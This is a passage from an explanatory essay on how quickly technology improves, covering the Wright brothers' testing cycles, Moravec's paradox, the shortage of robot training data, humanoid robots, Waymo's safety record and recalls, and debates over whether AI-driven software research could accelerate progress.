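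Developers can add kerbs to a simulation, but friction is harder to model. Goldberg explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and microscopic roughness, which are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

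### Gliders and a wind tunnel

The Wright brothers succeeded partly because they found ways to shorten their cycle of testing and redesign. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 flights before a crash killed him in 1896, but Wilbur Wright calculated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. The brothers went to Kitty Hawk in North Carolina for its strong winds, which would keep a glider up longer, and its soft sand, which made crashes less dangerous. They often flew their gliders as kites, with nobody on board.

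The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Each full-size glider took weeks to build and a long journey to test, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop in Ohio, using a six-foot wooden box with a fan at one end. In about two months they tested as many as 200 miniature wings. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which they flew between 700 and 1,000 times in a few weeks, improving the controls as they went. Their powered aeroplane first flew in December 1903.

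The Wright brothers' rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine about four times as powerful as theirs. He had flown small models successfully but tested his full-size aircraft with a pilot only twice, in October and December 1903. Both times it fell into the Potomac River. The comparison fits Kokotajlo's view that trial and error decided who flew first, and it shows that a more powerful engine helps little if every test wrecks the aircraft.

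A new airliner takes longer to develop than the Wrights took to get from their first glider to powered flight, even though engineers now have far better wind tunnels and can simulate airflow on computers. Airliners are much more complicated, and a failure in service can kill hundreds of people, so manufacturers and regulators test them for much longer.

The pace of aviation is therefore probably too slow a guide for forecasting progress in programs that translate or proofread, which don't have to wait for prototypes. It is a better guide for robots that cook or lay bricks. Aviation also shows that many rounds of improvement don't guarantee progress in every respect. Today's airliners are hardly any faster than the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and fuel costs money, and a shorter development cycle would not have changed either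 fact.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that researchers could fairly easily get a computer to match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to perfect perception and movement, so these seem effortless to us. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it seems harder than it is.

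*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out can create the paradox. Suppose there are a hundred tasks:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
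| Easy for people | 40 | 10 |
| Hard for people | 10 | 40 |

Across all hundred, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines correlate at 0.6. Among the twenty tasks that interest researchers, the correlation is −1.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the weaker claim that difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but programs didn't match people at picking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The paradox is also a bad basis for forecasts, because vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until neural networks and faster chips changed that within a few years.

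In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, favours a shortage of data as the explanation for the paradox. It points out that people write a great deal about mathematics but almost nothing about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If this explanation is right, robots should improve as recordings of physical work accumulate, even at skills that evolved long ago.

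The order in which robots have acquired physical skills supports this kind of explanation. Fortune (2025) reported conference speakers as saying that robots could do backflips but that many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Moravec's explanation doesn't account for this difference, because evolution has refined balance as thoroughly as grasping. Simulation does account for it, because backflips are easy to practise on a computer and grasping isn't. Mathematics is also easy to practise on a computer, since a proof checker can test attempts without physical trials. Moravec's paradox still describes many of the differences between machines and people in late 2026, but the speed and cost of practice seem to predict progress better than how hard a task is for people.

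### Specialised and general robots

Most working robots are specialists. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that one German company sells more than a thousand varieties of two-fingered gripper. A household can keep a thousand specialised programs on one computer, but fifty specialised machines for fifty chores would fill the house and stand idle most of the day. This is one reason to build humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies. A single humanoid could still run fifty specialised programs, so building one doesn't settle whether one general program would do as well.

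In April 2026, Physical Intelligence tested a single general model against the separate specialists it had previously trained for jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the general model matched the specialists' success rates and worked as fast or faster. But the general model had learned partly from recordings of the specialists at work, so its success doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

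The general model could also attempt jobs that none of the specialists had learned. Asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, it completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. After several rounds of this coaching, the developers trained it to generate the instructions itself. It also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though it had no training in folding laundry with those arms. It succeeded as often as expert human operators did on their first try with them. The office's machines lack even this limited ability to adapt.

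Other developers report similar progress. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes a model from the Californian company Figure that transfers skills to unfamiliar homes and objects. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) reports that one measure of how well language models control robots doubles every two months. It also reports that experts expect the first million humanoids to reach American homes in 5 to 15 years. According to Hindustan Times, the average humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, cost 72% less in 2025 than in 2023.

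Few of these robots do ordinary work yet. More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection, according to a market-research firm cited by Hindustan Times. Black (2026) warns in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that videos can also mislead, because a person with a remote control is usually behind the staged ones.

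### The shortage of robot data

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Training a robot requires video combined with a record of the robot's own movements, and the largest collection reported by August 2025 held about one year of such data. People gather it by steering a robot through a task repeatedly. At that rate, Goldberg writes, collecting a robot data set as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but extracting precise three-dimensional movements from it is an unsolved problem.

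The 100,000-year figure assumes that the number of robots stays the same. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording eight hours a day, would collect about 3,300 years of data annually and close the gap in 30 years. A fleet of 100,000 would take three years. Robots may also need less data than language models did, especially if they start from a model that can already recognise everyday objects such as teapots.

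Robots need varied recordings as well as many of them, because a million recordings of the same weld teach a robot little. Asimov, a San Francisco company, records homes by sending in cleaners covered in sensors. Hindustan Times reports that the first three-hour visit is free and later ones start at $10 an hour, apparently because a home the company has already recorded is worth less to it than a new one.

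Goldberg proposes developing general-purpose robots by starting with specialised ones. Robots that do one job well enough to be profitable can collect data while they work, and their makers can use that data to extend them to related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, and has moved on to stacking them. To make the robots reliable from the start, Goldberg recommends combining learned models with traditional engineering, in which people write out the geometry and physics. He expects learning alone to outperform this combination eventually, as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts.

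### Whether robots need touch

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In September 2025 he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids will do manual work as well as people and more cheaply. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

A robot that learns from video never receives the touch information that guides a human hand. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks adds that machines learned speech and vision from recordings made with technology that engineers had developed to preserve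 what people hear and see. There is no comparable way to record touch and play it back.

Brooks supported his case with fifteen household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics", such as using a key and cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Within about three months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The robot had simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson explains that it can judge force using a camera near the gripper, which shows how far a knife bends or bread squashes. He had thought that home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

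The result shows that not all such tasks require touch. There was already some evidence for this in the match experiment, since the woman did eventually light the match. But Brooks's doubts about useful work remain, because the robot succeeded only 52% of the time on average. Holson warns that it might fail with a different table, lamp or sock, and that each step towards handling such variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

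The attempt also shows how the two kinds of cycle differ within one machine. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data because the model had already learned from many other robot tasks. A model without that preparation completed none of them. But the robot couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside. More training couldn't have fixed this, so the developers had to wait for the next version of the hardware.

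### Driverless taxis

Waymo is the best example of a specialised physical machine that outperforms people on average. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with similar human drivers, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. They give more than half a million rides a week. Holson points out that Waymo was testing on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

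Part of the delay comes from how much driving it takes to prove that a self-driving car is safe. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, the probability that an equally dangerous car drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). For that probability to be as low as 5%, n must be about 3/r. In the United States, where r is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, this comes to about 250 million miles without a death. Injuries are much more common, so their rate takes fewer miles to measure. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so the miles behind its record come from many versions.

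A good average can also hide trouble with unusual situations. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service after cars drove into construction zones. It made changes and gradually resumed service from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed stretch of freeway, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says nobody was hurt.

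Waymo's two recalls show that software makes it easy to send a fix to every car, but engineers must first work out what to send. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the update for hand signals by 6 November, but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls two weeks later. An update may also fail to fix the problem. Regulators are investigating an earlier one that was supposed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, because most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

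Remote staff also help cars that get into difficulty. Waymo handles ordinary city driving better than most drivers do, but it still relies on engineers and remote staff for some of its adaptation. A closed lane poses the same kind of problem for Waymo as the new customs form does for the office.

### Whether AI research could speed up through software alone

If software improves fastest, the software that does AI research is an obvious candidate for rapid improvement. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of some short research tasks unaided. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have examined what would happen if AI systems took over the rest. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving its software, improving chip technology and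 producing more chips. Better software needs no new factories, so it could come first.

Whether progress would accelerate depends partly on what Davidson and Houlden call the returns to software research, r. A simplified model shows why. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Doubling the efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each new doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

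2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so doublings that start at 12 months shrink to 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 1, they stay at 12 months. If r is 0.5, they lengthen to 24 and then 48 months. Even accelerating progress must eventually stop, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software is from its limits.

The model leaves out experiments. AI researchers need chips to test ideas for better training methods, and the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this limit among the strongest objections. Suppose that, in the simplified model, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research only 1.41 times because they have to wait for the same chips. With r at 2, each doubling then takes as long as the last (1.41 ÷ 1.41 = 1), and the acceleration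 disappears.

Supporters can reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Forethought makes a similar point about training data, arguing that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. These efficiency gains help small experiments more than the largest ones, which use all the available chips however efficient the software is. In discussing the objection, Epoch AI takes it as obvious that limited computing power would slow the process somewhat, and treats the useful question as how much. Nobody has yet measured this well enough to settle whether progress would accelerate.

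Very fast progress in software would not by itself produce physical technology as quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. But it criticises forecasters for assuming that advanced spacecraft or molecular machines would follow in a year or two, without working out how hard these are to build. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years.

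Medicine has similar delays. In January 2020 Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. That was exceptionally fast, because infections were common and money was plentiful. Trials of an ordinary new drug usually take more than five years, and a trial that measures five-year survival must last at least that long, however quickly a machine designed the drug.

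Other physical processes may have much more room to speed up. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build and that might double in size within weeks. But the calculation depends on having robots that can already do the building, including any repairs and improvisation needed on a construction site.
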